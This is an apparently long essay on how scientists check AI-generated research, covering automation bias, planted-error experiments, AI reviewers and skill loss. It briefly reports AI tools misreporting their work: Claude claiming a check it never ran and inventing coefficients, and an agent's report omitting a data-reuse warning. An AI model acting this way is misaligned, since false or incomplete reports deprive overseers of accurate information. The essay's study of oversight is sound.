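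Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary information, suggests that unhurried reading only partly protects against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, notes that most researchers link the bias to multitasking. But it also appears when people have a single task, and this may be partly because the output is difficult to verify. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Verifying a scientific result is often both difficult and laborious.

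*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in another four. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias gave domain experts a task from their own work. Where experts doing familiar tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. Scientists who check results in their own field resemble these experts, so rates from online workers probably overstate how complacent such scientists are. However, a scientist who receives an entire project, with its data, code and text, has more to check than an expert judging one recommendation.

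### Planted errors

Researchers can directly measure how well people check work by planting errors in it and counting how many they find. Godlee and colleagues in 1998 and Schroter and colleagues in 2008 did this with manuscripts given to reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the reviewers missed most of the errors.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind on AI-generated research. DiscoveryAgent is an AI research agent that records every step and comes with "audit agents", separate AI tools that search the record and answer questions about it. The researchers took an AI-written paper about one of the system's projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins. They had language models propose false statements that contradicted the code or the logs. They then removed the easy errors and those that nobody was likely to find in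 the time allowed, which left 36.

Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four received only the paper and the code, and could not use AI. Together they found one of the planted errors, an average of 0.25 per person. The other four also had the logs and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5 each.

The reviewers without AI reported 21 problems. Only one matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real faults in the paper. Complacency probably doesn't explain the low score, since everyone knew that the task was to find errors. Reviewers had only an hour to compare a paper with a codebase, and the researchers had made the errors hard to find. The size of the difference between the groups is very uncertain, because there were only eight participants and the developers of the audit agent ran the test. But even the better group missed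 about nine errors in ten, so reviewers who can probe finished work may still miss what is wrong with it in an hour's review.

In a larger experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who program in Python six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the fault. In the other two it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

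Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. The time they spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect once they had seen it.

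The rarity of errors cannot explain these misses, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of six tasks. Participants had good reason to distrust the agent, yet they still accepted work that passed a check they knew to be incomplete. The experiment supports Bainbridge's statement that automatic systems "should fail obviously", since participants readily noticed the visible failures.

The order of the tasks also gives a hint of complacency. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. A single good result may have been enough to make them relax again. The comparison is fragile, though, because the 11 tasks came from six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after seeing a visible failure than before it.

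Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in their first three solutions and 51% in the next three, which they started after seeing how the first three had done. Practice may explain some of the rise, but feedback had also helped Mackworth's observers. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowing their subject may therefore protect scientists more than practice at supervising tools.

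Both experiments lasted a few hours at most, which is too short to test whether scientists become complacent. To test that, researchers would have to plant occasional errors in the output of a tool that is usually right and track over months whether the scientists using it catch a smaller share of them.

### From producing to evaluating

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why attentive people miss so much. It reviews studies of people using AI to write code and text, compares them with older research on automation, and finds that in both, the person's main job changed from producing work to evaluating it. The change is relative, since writing a good prompt is also a kind of production.

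Someone evaluating a piece of work starts with less knowledge of it than the person who did it. A programmer who has written a function knows which line gave trouble and looks there first when something breaks. Programmers debugging AI-generated code told researchers that they could not use their intuition about where the bug might be, and some rewrote the code or gave up on it. They lacked a version of Bainbridge's working picture, in this case a picture of how somebody else's finished work came about. Unless an AI tool has recorded which steps of its analysis were doubtful, a scientist reading the analysis has to reconstruct the work to find them.

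Reconstructing the reasoning behind an AI tool's work can take more time than the tool saves. In one experiment that Simkute and colleagues describe, programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, failed to complete their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. Bainbridge cited a similar result from 1980, in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer's. Copilot has improved greatly since that experiment, so its result is a poor guide to how much time AI tools save now. The evaluator's lack of background is a more lasting problem, because even with a better tool, the evaluator won't have done the work and so can't remember doing it.

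The amount of output adds to the difficulty. Programmers faced with many suggestions at once skimmed them for familiar keywords and structures. Simkute and colleagues compare these programmers with stock traders who moved from making trades to monitoring automated ones. The traders could not follow each trade in real time, so they monitored trading more generally and missed more individual trades.

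Research agents can produce papers fast enough to force the same choice on scientists. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a system called FARS that ran for more than 417 hours from February 12, 2026, and wrote over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours, day and night. A person reviewing them 40 hours a week would have roughly 36 minutes for each, which is less than the reviewers in the DiscoveryAgent experiment had.

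### More results and fewer wrong ones

An invented example shows how a higher volume of results can offset better accuracy. Suppose a scientist produces 20 results a year without AI. One in five is wrong, and she catches 70% of the wrong ones before publication. With an AI tool, she produces 200 results a year, of which only one in twenty is wrong. She has less time to check each result and has learned that the tool is usually right, so she catches only half of the wrong ones. In both cases, she accepts every correct result.

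| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong at first | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong results caught | 2.8 | 5 |
| Wrong results accepted | 1.2 | 5 |
| All results accepted | 17.2 | 195 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 7.0% | 2.6% |

She now publishes about four times as many errors, although each published result is less likely to be wrong. Only part of the increase comes from weaker checking. If she still caught 70% of the errors, three wrong results would get through instead of the earlier 1.2. Because she now catches only 50%, five get through. To keep the number at 1.2, she would have to catch 88% of the errors, compared with the 70% she caught when she had ten times as long for each result.

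Whether the share or the number of errors matters more depends on how people use the results. Someone who needs one reliable measurement benefits from the lower share. The number matters more if each error does separate damage, for example by sending another laboratory on a fruitless six-month project, or if somebody has to find and correct every mistake. The number also matters to the scientist herself, because she has signed all 195 papers.

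By one measure, AI tools made this scientist's output more reliable even though her checking got worse, so the example does not show that they make science less reliable. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real laboratory, and different ones can reverse the result. If the tool's error rate fell to 1%, only two of the 200 results would be wrong and one would pass her check, fewer than before she used AI. The example also treats all errors as equal, but those that remain after a tool improves may be subtler than its earlier ones, and so harder to catch.

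A fall in the catch rate can also go unnoticed. In the example, the scientist finds 2.8 wrong results in the first year and five in the second, so she may conclude that she has become a more careful checker.

### AI reviewers as alarms

Bainbridge's remedy for poor vigilance was an automatic alarm and, if necessary, "alarms on alarms". The equivalent for research is an AI reviewer that reads a paper or a project's record and flags likely errors. It is not subject to boredom, and it is cheap enough to run on everything.

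Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found an even wider range using astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while reviewers built on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) caught fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones. A laboratory that installs an AI reviewer without testing it could get either kind.

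An AI reviewer also needs access to the research record. In a separate test, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report and made 25 of them false. They scored AI auditors on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed falsehoods and false accusations. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with only the report. A journal that gives an AI reviewer only the manuscript may be withholding most of the information it needs to detect errors.

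Any alarm will sometimes sound when nothing is wrong, and Bainbridge warned that a "proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help". GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and he did not measure how many were mistaken. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may have identified real faults in the original papers, and it takes an expert to tell which. *To Err Is Human* (2025) judged 316 of an AI checker's complaints by hand to find out how often they were justified.

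False alarms become a larger share of all alarms as research tools improve. Suppose the invented scientist uses an AI reviewer that catches 70% of wrong results and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. In her year without AI research tools, it would flag 2.8 wrong results and 1.6 correct ones, so most alarms would be justified. Among her 200 AI-generated results, it would flag seven wrong ones and 19 correct ones. Almost three in four alarms would now be false, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before on both wrong and correct results. People often ignore or switch off alarms that are usually false, and the scientist would then have to rely on her own attention again.

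A person can also trust an alarm too much. The arithmetic in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) shows why even a mediocre second checker should help. If a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI tool catches 60%, and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, compared with 20% for the person alone. But if having the tool makes the person relax and catch only half the hazards, both miss 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and the tool has added nothing. The 8% figure is also too low if the person and the tool tend to miss the same errors.

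Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm applies here too, because a paper with no flagged errors looks the same whether the AI reviewer found it sound or missed a fault. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, he had deleted from one paper the statements about preregistration (a public record of the analysis plan, made in advance) and about having reported every measure. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Queen and colleagues also had auditors check the records of a different coding agent. The agent's report no longer included a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to grade it, and all three auditors missed the deletion.

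Pal and Mueller propose that scientists with hundreds of AI-written papers to assess use AI review scores and comments to choose which ones to read closely. They warn that AI reviewers may make errors similar to those in the research, and that their tool does not replace expert review. About three-quarters of the FARS papers they studied scored in the same "acceptable" band. If the AI reviewer missed a serious fault in one of these, the paper's score would give scientists no reason to read it.

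A laboratory could test its AI reviewer by regularly slipping papers with known errors into the queue and recording how many it catches. Bainbridge rejected the related idea of making automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Testing the reviewer avoids that problem, since the planted errors never enter the research. It would also give the scientist feedback on what the checker missed, which helped the Clock Test participants and which ordinary checking rarely provides. However, the test can cover only the kinds of error that somebody thinks to plant, and Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely his planted errors resemble those in real papers.

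## Loss of checking skill in trained experts

A scientist can give a result her full attention and still miss an error because she has lost the skill to recognise it. Bainbridge's third premise begins with this loss of skill in operators who no longer run the plant by hand. Supervision would weaken a scientist's checking in the same way only if skills decay when people stop using them, supervising a machine does not exercise them, and checking a result takes the same skills as producing it.

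### What pilots forget

The best evidence that unused skills decay comes from aviation. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

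Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same split in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They had 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. All 16 had trained extensively in flying without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), but only two still practised it even occasionally. With both off, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in five of 48 cases on the way to the airport, compared with one of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues judged these skills rusty but largely intact.

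Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to find their way by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and advances through the steps of the route. None of them had kept up this skill. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but seven misplaced the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. The serious errors came when pilots did not look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

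Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. They inferred the loss of skill from what the pilots said about their training, and some of the pilots may never have been much better at navigating. However, their results agree with those of the 1971 experiment, in which the researchers knew that the pilots had once been proficient.

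If scientists' skills fade in the same pattern, a chemist who stops doing her own experiments would lose the ability to keep track of a long synthesis and work out the next step before she lost her skill at pipetting. That would make her worse at checking, which depends much more on following the work than on manual skill.

### Supervision as practice

A supervisor may get some practice by closely following what the machine is doing. Airlines expect their pilots to do this by backing up the computer's calculations with rough ones of their own and comparing each new course with the chart. Bainbridge was doubtful about a related arrangement, in which a computer advises the operator, and wrote that an operator who follows its advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

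About every two minutes during the flights, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with full automation on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates also keep their skill. But an easily distracted pilot would make more errors on the day of the test even without having lost any skill, and a correlation among 16 pilots cannot separate the two explanations.

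Accountants at a Finnish IT company had less reason than pilots to follow what their software was doing. For over a decade they used a program that calculated depreciation, the yearly fall in value of equipment and other long-lived assets. The program also reconciled the different figures that Finnish accounting and tax rules can give for the same asset, and it filled in the tax forms. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened after the company replaced the program in 2015 with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people.

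The old program had a built-in guide to its logic, but the accountants had rarely opened it. They had also got little from training seminars on changes in tax law, since the software would handle the changes anyway. When the company was choosing features for the new system, the accountants could not say what they needed because they did not know everything the old one had done. One of the missing features allocated certain depreciation differences to their assets. Someone had dismissed it as a "luxury feature". Nobody did the allocations by hand, and according to one accountant, a year passed before anyone noticed.

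The evidence that the accountants forgot their skills is essentially one person's recollection, though the case is often described as a whole group losing its skills. Lenharo (2026), for example, says in the *Nature* article *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only two accountants and their manager had used both systems. One of these accountants had done the work by hand before the program arrived and had lost the skill. The other had never learned it, and nobody tested either of them. The missing allocations are better evidence, because they show that people responsible for a task did not know that part of it existed.

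*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on what appears to be the same company, describes a self-reinforcing process. As people rely more on automation, they pay less attention to what it does and whether its output makes sense, and they stop keeping up their own knowledge. Their skill then erodes, often without their noticing. Losing an obsolete skill does no harm, according to the paper, but problems arise when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. This could easily happen to scientists, because they still put their names on their papers.

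Supervision can therefore give a person a lot of practice or almost none. Schwartz found so many errors in Claude's calculation that he had to work through the physics himself. A more reliable tool would have given him less reason to do so, and he might have ended up more like the accountants.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, among other things, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. According to Lenharo, each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the system was available only on some days.

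*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The detection rate was still lower after AI exposure when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

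But the study was observational, and the review points out that seasonal variation, other trends over time or a change in the mix of patients might explain the fall. For example, if the clinics tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still doing colonoscopies by hand, and three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who use AI continuously may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. An earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking the screen. The Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for the marks and kept doing so when they worked without AI.

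A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three of the six did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse. AI improved detection only among the seven less experienced doctors, and only while they were using it.

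Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, told Lenharo that more research was needed to confirm deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues think the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss that appears while doctors use AI could fade once they stop. But the Norwegian doctors did many colonoscopies without AI in the last phase, so some may have lost skill and then regained it through practice.

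The trial is also weaker evidence against deskilling than its size suggests. AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the trial cannot rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial counted polyps by size, whereas the Polish study counted confirmed adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady over three years, but caution that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide a loss.

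Many scientists work more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, because they use AI for some tasks and do others alone in the same week. If the Polish result is real, their unaided work could get worse even though they still do it regularly. Neither study tested whether its doctors had stopped looking carefully or had forgotten what to look for, and these problems need different remedies.

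### Scientists' expectations about their own skills

No study appears to have measured this loss in working scientists. Lenharo's examples are physicians, software engineers and accountants. Researchers do worry about it. In *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, the scientist Wouter Mol (2026) calls the loss of skills the most common fear about AI that he hears, though this is his impression, not a survey result. In a survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of American physicians feared losing skills through overreliance on AI. This doesn't show how many have lost skills, because people may fear losing skills they still have or fail to notice that they have lost them.

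To find out whether experienced scientists lose skill after adopting an AI tool, researchers would have to test them without AI before they adopt it and again about a year later, and give the same tests to colleagues who had not adopted it. The tests would need to cover both doing the work and finding errors in it, since a scientist might get worse at one and not the other.

Some scientists think the fear is misplaced because better skills will replace the lost ones. Six Chinese researchers discussed this in *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化*, published in *Guangming Daily* (光明日报) in October 2026. Chen Xiaole, a pharmacy researcher at Fujian Medical University, said that AI would not make research ability degenerate. Chen studies peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and used to spend weeks or months isolating one active peptide. A complex sample could match more than a hundred candidate sequences,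 and Chen had to work through the logic of each. AI can now predict early on which candidates are worth pursuing. Chen thinks that the definition of research ability changes with the tools, and that researchers can put more effort into work that needs scientific judgement.

Zhang Zhengde, of the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, described an AI system that works out a material's three-dimensional structure from X-ray measurements in seconds instead of hours. He argued that such systems force scientists to spell out knowledge they used to carry in their heads, including which assumptions need testing and which results need review. If he is right, using AI could improve some of the skills needed for checking.

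The history of statistical software offers this view some support. The sociologist Yongjun Zhang notes in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) that software took over calculation in the social sciences between the 1970s and 1990s and left reasoning and interpretation to people. Researchers today rarely calculate a regression by hand, and few would say that this makes them worse at judging one. But Zhang thinks AI agents are different because they also take over part of the reasoning. If he is right, statistical software is a poor precedent, because researchers who stopped calculating by hand kept practising the skills they used to judge the results.

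Two other researchers in the newspaper were more worried. One of them, Ye Tao, an engineer at the China University of Mining and Technology in Beijing, works on combining data from cameras and motion sensors. When the devices' clocks disagree, a researcher should ask where the error comes from, how much harm an error of one millisecond or a few dozen microseconds would do, and whether to correct it in hardware or software. Someone who only asks AI for a solution may never learn why the method works or when it would fail. In Ye's view, scientists who define their own problems and tests, and ask AI to attack their conclusions, may think more deeply than before, but those who hand everything over to AI will gradually lose the ability to work independently.

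Miao Dongjing, of China's National Institute of Metrology, expects experts' sense of where an error might be to weaken first. This sense depends on intuition built up over years of hands-on work, whereas correcting an error can follow a standard procedure. Miao says that the person losing this sense may not notice.

None of the six offered measurements of anyone's skill, and both sides could be right. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* sets out several possible futures for doctors, including one in which their expertise shifts from memorising facts to validating AI output and another in which experienced doctors become worse at diagnosis without AI. Both could happen to the same doctor. She would then be an expert at validating diagnoses she could no longer make herself, and her patients would depend on whether that can work.

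### Checking without doing

In mathematics, checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Scientists could forget how to do this kind of work and still check it well, but not all scientific work is like this.

A physicist who no longer derives formulas can still check whether the units agree, put in numbers, and test whether the formula gives the known answer in a simple case. Some proofs can be checked more thoroughly. Miao describes how the mathematician Terence Tao has AI write a proof and then uses software to check it line by line. The software can confirm that the proof is valid, but a person still has to decide whether it proves the statement they meant. A formula can also be correct for a different system from the one under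 study, as happened in Schwartz's calculation. To catch that, the physicist needs to know what the right formula should contain, which she probably learned by deriving formulas.

The same problem arises with code. Suppose an AI tool merges two tables of patients and drops everyone whose date of birth is missing. The program runs without errors, and the graphs look normal. A scientist who has not programmed for years could catch the mistake by counting the patients before and after the merge, which takes no programming skill. But she would first have to suspect that a merge can drop patients, and many researchers learn that by making the mistake in their own work.

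In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners did. We can learn little about lost skill from this comparison, because the experiment included no experts who had stopped programming. Beginners have never had the skill, whereas an expert who stops may remember which mistakes to look for long after she has become slow and clumsy at writing code.

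A chemist who no longer runs syntheses can still tell from a spectrum, a measurement that helps identify what a sample contains, that a robot has made the wrong substance. She may find it harder to work out why. The clue might have been a colour change or a solid that formed too early, which she would have noticed at the bench but the robot may not have recorded. If she has not seen such things for years, she may also stop thinking to ask about them.

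Laboratory tests can make up for some lost skill, but only for the results that are tested. Chen Xiaole admires a project on marine proteins that used AI to choose 20 of 96 strong candidate peptides for testing. If the AI chose a useless peptide, the test would reveal it, even if nobody in the laboratory could still analyse peptides by hand. But if the AI wrongly rejected one of the other 76, no test would show the mistake, and somebody would need to know enough about peptides to question the rejection.

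In each of these cases, carrying out a check takes less skill than doing the work. Deciding which check to carry out is harder and seems to depend on experience of how the work goes wrong. Chen Xi, of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives an example from mapping the brain of a young zebrafish, which involves cutting it into 22,887 slices and aligning the images. When the alignment was not accurate enough, Chen asked a language model what would follow if the errors were systematic instead of random. The model suggested several causes, including distorted images and slices in the wrong order. Suspecting a systematic error was harder than thinking of its causes, and Chen did so after years of struggling with alignment errors that built up from slice to slice.

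Casner and colleagues came closest to testing whether this kind of suspicion survives. Without telling the pilots, they switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. When the altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 pilots checked the other altimeters, which were working. Twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked. When the heading indicator was wrong, only nine pilots worked out the problem.

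The pilots kept their sense that something was wrong better than their ability to deal with it, which is the reverse of Miao's prediction. But the faults produced strange readings right in front of them. A wrong assumption in an analysis may produce no visible sign, so a scientist would have to suspect it without one. The pilots' success is therefore only weak evidence that scientists would notice such faults.

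The third fault that Casner and colleagues introduced was closer to the scientist's problem. They blocked the system that supplies all the airspeed indicators, so every indicator was wrong in the same way. Fifteen of the 16 pilots correctly cross-checked their instruments but found no reliable airspeed reading to compare with. Fifteen also slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Comparing the airspeed indicators could not help, so the pilots needed to understand how the aircraft should behave to work out what was wrong.

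### Hands-on practice for unknown faults

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and said those readers must provide simulator practice instead. A crude simulator would be enough to teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they would need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

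She also noted that simulator training is limited because "unknown faults cannot be simulated". A trainer can present faults that are new to the operator, but only ones the trainer has thought of. She therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses to particular faults. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then kept them in the plant to provide intelligence.

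The pilots' results support her warning. Seven of the 16 said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. A laboratory that trained its scientists on the same handful of planted errors every year might get the same result. It could instead vary the errors, keep them secret, and reward people for the tests they tried as well as the errors they found. That would give them practice at investigating, which should be useful even for faults that nobody has planted.

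Hands-on periods largely avoid this difficulty, because nobody has to invent the faults. A scientist who analyses one dataset a month herself from the raw files will meet whatever problems the data contain, including some that no trainer would have thought of. If she finishes before looking at the AI tool's analysis, she can compare the two and investigate any differences. This gives her the practice and feedback that Bainbridge thought people needed.

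Mol recommends a lighter form of practice. When he needs to understand something, he tells his AI tool to withhold the answer and question him until he works it out. He offers no evidence that this preserves skill, but it does make him do the reasoning. It gives him less practice at deciding what to ask, because the tool asks the questions. By Bainbridge's reasoning, it therefore prepares him less well for unknown faults than doing a whole piece of work alone.

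It is unclear how much practice is enough. The 1971 flying experiment suggests that people need to refresh mental skills more often than every four months, however well they first learned them, but nobody knows whether the same is true for chemists or statisticians.

Working by hand also teaches people mainly about the mistakes that people make. A chemist at the bench learns what happens when she adds a reagent too quickly, but not that a language model may report a check it never carried out, as Claude did to Schwartz. Bench work can maintain her understanding of chemistry, which she needs to recognise an implausible result, whatever its cause. To learn how a particular tool goes wrong, she also has to study that tool's failures, and each new version may fail in new ways.

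## Skills that new scientists may never acquire

Students who learn their trade with an AI tool may never acquire the skills to do it by hand, as the second half of Bainbridge's third premise implies, whereas experts who stop working by hand may regain those skills with practice. Bainbridge thought that without suitable exercises, people would not understand much of what they were taught in a classroom, because nothing in their experience gave it meaning, and would not remember much of it, because they had never had to recall it while doing a job.

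The loss of skills can take a generation to show. An automated plant's record under former manual operators is a poor guide to how their successors will cope. Most scientists who supervise AI tools today also learned to do the work by hand, including Matthew Schwartz, who had been doing physics for decades before he checked Claude's calculation.

### Alice and Bob

In March 2026, the astrophysicist Minas Karamanis made much the same argument in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, a post on the blog ergosphere that doesn't mention Bainbridge. He asks readers to imagine a new professor with two doctoral students, Alice and Bob. Each gets a project that should take a beginner a year, though the professor could finish it in a month or two. Alice has to write software that measures a statistical pattern in the positions of galaxies, and Bob's project is similar.

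Alice reads papers with a pencil in her hand and rereads them when she gets confused. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, explain the methods, fix his code and the bugs its fixes introduce, and write the article. Their weekly meetings with the professor sound the same. After a year each has published one solid paper, and a university that counts papers cannot tell them apart. But Alice can now write an analysis from scratch and see from a plot that something is wrong with it, while Bob is still a beginner without the agent.

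The parable explains how a difference in training could stay hidden, but it is not evidence that the difference exists, because Karamanis decides what each student has learned. He even has Bob spend two weeks chasing an error after misreading a sign convention, the kind of struggle Karamanis thinks students learn most from.

His observations of real people are more useful, though they are one person's impressions. Colleagues in his research group use AI agents, get solid results and can explain every choice in their code. They "came to the tools after the training, not instead of it", whereas he sees new students turning to the agent before the textbook. He is not persuaded by the reply that better models will soon stop making mistakes like Claude's. He thinks better models will only widen the range of problems that people hand over, and the supervisor will still have to know what a right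 answer looks like.

Karamanis took his view of what a doctorate is for from Hogg (2026), *Why do we do astrophysics?*, a preprint that came out the month before. Hogg argues that students become astrophysicists by doing something new, not by reading, taking classes or repeating known measurements. He adds that nothing practical depends on the results, since it makes no difference to anyone's life whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. He therefore holds that people matter more than results, and that a professor should give a student a piece of work only if the student will benefit from doing it. Hogg is uncomfortable hearing that a language model does some task "better than a graduate student", because the student is there to learn.

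Hogg thinks that if machines did most of the research, people would stop becoming astrophysicists and eventually there would be none. He also opposes banning them, because he thinks a ban would violate academic freedom and require constant policing, and he admits he has not found a middle way. His claim about learning is stricter than Bainbridge's, because it rules out exercises with known answers as well as lectures. He presents it as something his colleagues can agree on and gives no evidence for it.

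### Replies to Karamanis and Hogg

József Vass rejects Hogg's starting point in *The Machines Are Fine, So Is Using Them — The System Is Not!*, which he wrote with Claude Opus 4.6. He argues that science exists to produce knowledge and trains people so that the work can continue. If the results of astrophysics did not matter, he argues, the public would be paying for an expensive training programme whose graduates mostly leave the field, which would be a reason to cut its funding. This is a good objection to Hogg's account of why students matter, but it does not solve the problem of never-skilling. Someone who cares only about results still needs people who can tell whether those results are right, and Vass accepts that where future supervisors will come from is a real question.

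He proposes stricter admissions because he thinks anyone with a bachelor's degree should already be able to read papers, write code and evaluate results. In his view, if Bob cannot tell when Claude is inventing coefficients, the university should not have admitted him. But Schwartz himself missed Claude's worst error at first, so a bachelor's degree is unlikely to prepare anyone to catch it. Stricter admissions would also move the problem to undergraduate courses, where students have the same tools. Vass says he would ban AI for everyone without a doctorate if the decision were his and anyone could enforce the ban. Since nobody can, he wants universities to test students' understanding with demanding oral exams.

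Rao (2026), in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, blames the practice of judging astrophysicists by how many papers they publish, which leads professors to take on students and postdoctoral researchers for routine work so that they can publish more. He assumes that AI can write papers but cannot do original astrophysics. On that assumption, the number of papers would no longer be a useful measure, so professors would have no reason to hire cheap labour and would return to thinking about the universe. Postdoctoral jobs would disappear, and people might earn their doctorates while employed as astrophysicists.

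Rao admits that his evidence is anecdotal. His forecast also leaves a gap in scientists' training. He expects newcomers to learn the finer points of research by "grinding" after they get a tenure-track job, but he also expects AI to have taken over the routine tasks that made up the grinding.

Karamanis agrees with both critics about the rewards. He calls Bob's behaviour rational, because hiring committees favour people with more papers. Bad incentives may well explain why students delegate their work, and better ones might stop them, but a student's reason for delegating doesn't change how much they learn.

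Another reply is that every generation of scientists drops some manual skills without harm. In a footnote, Hogg considers a version of this argument, that a calculator does long division better than a seventh grader, who needs to do it only to learn the concept. He answers that doctoral students should be writing code, reading the literature and plotting results, but he gives no general test for which skills students need and which they can drop.

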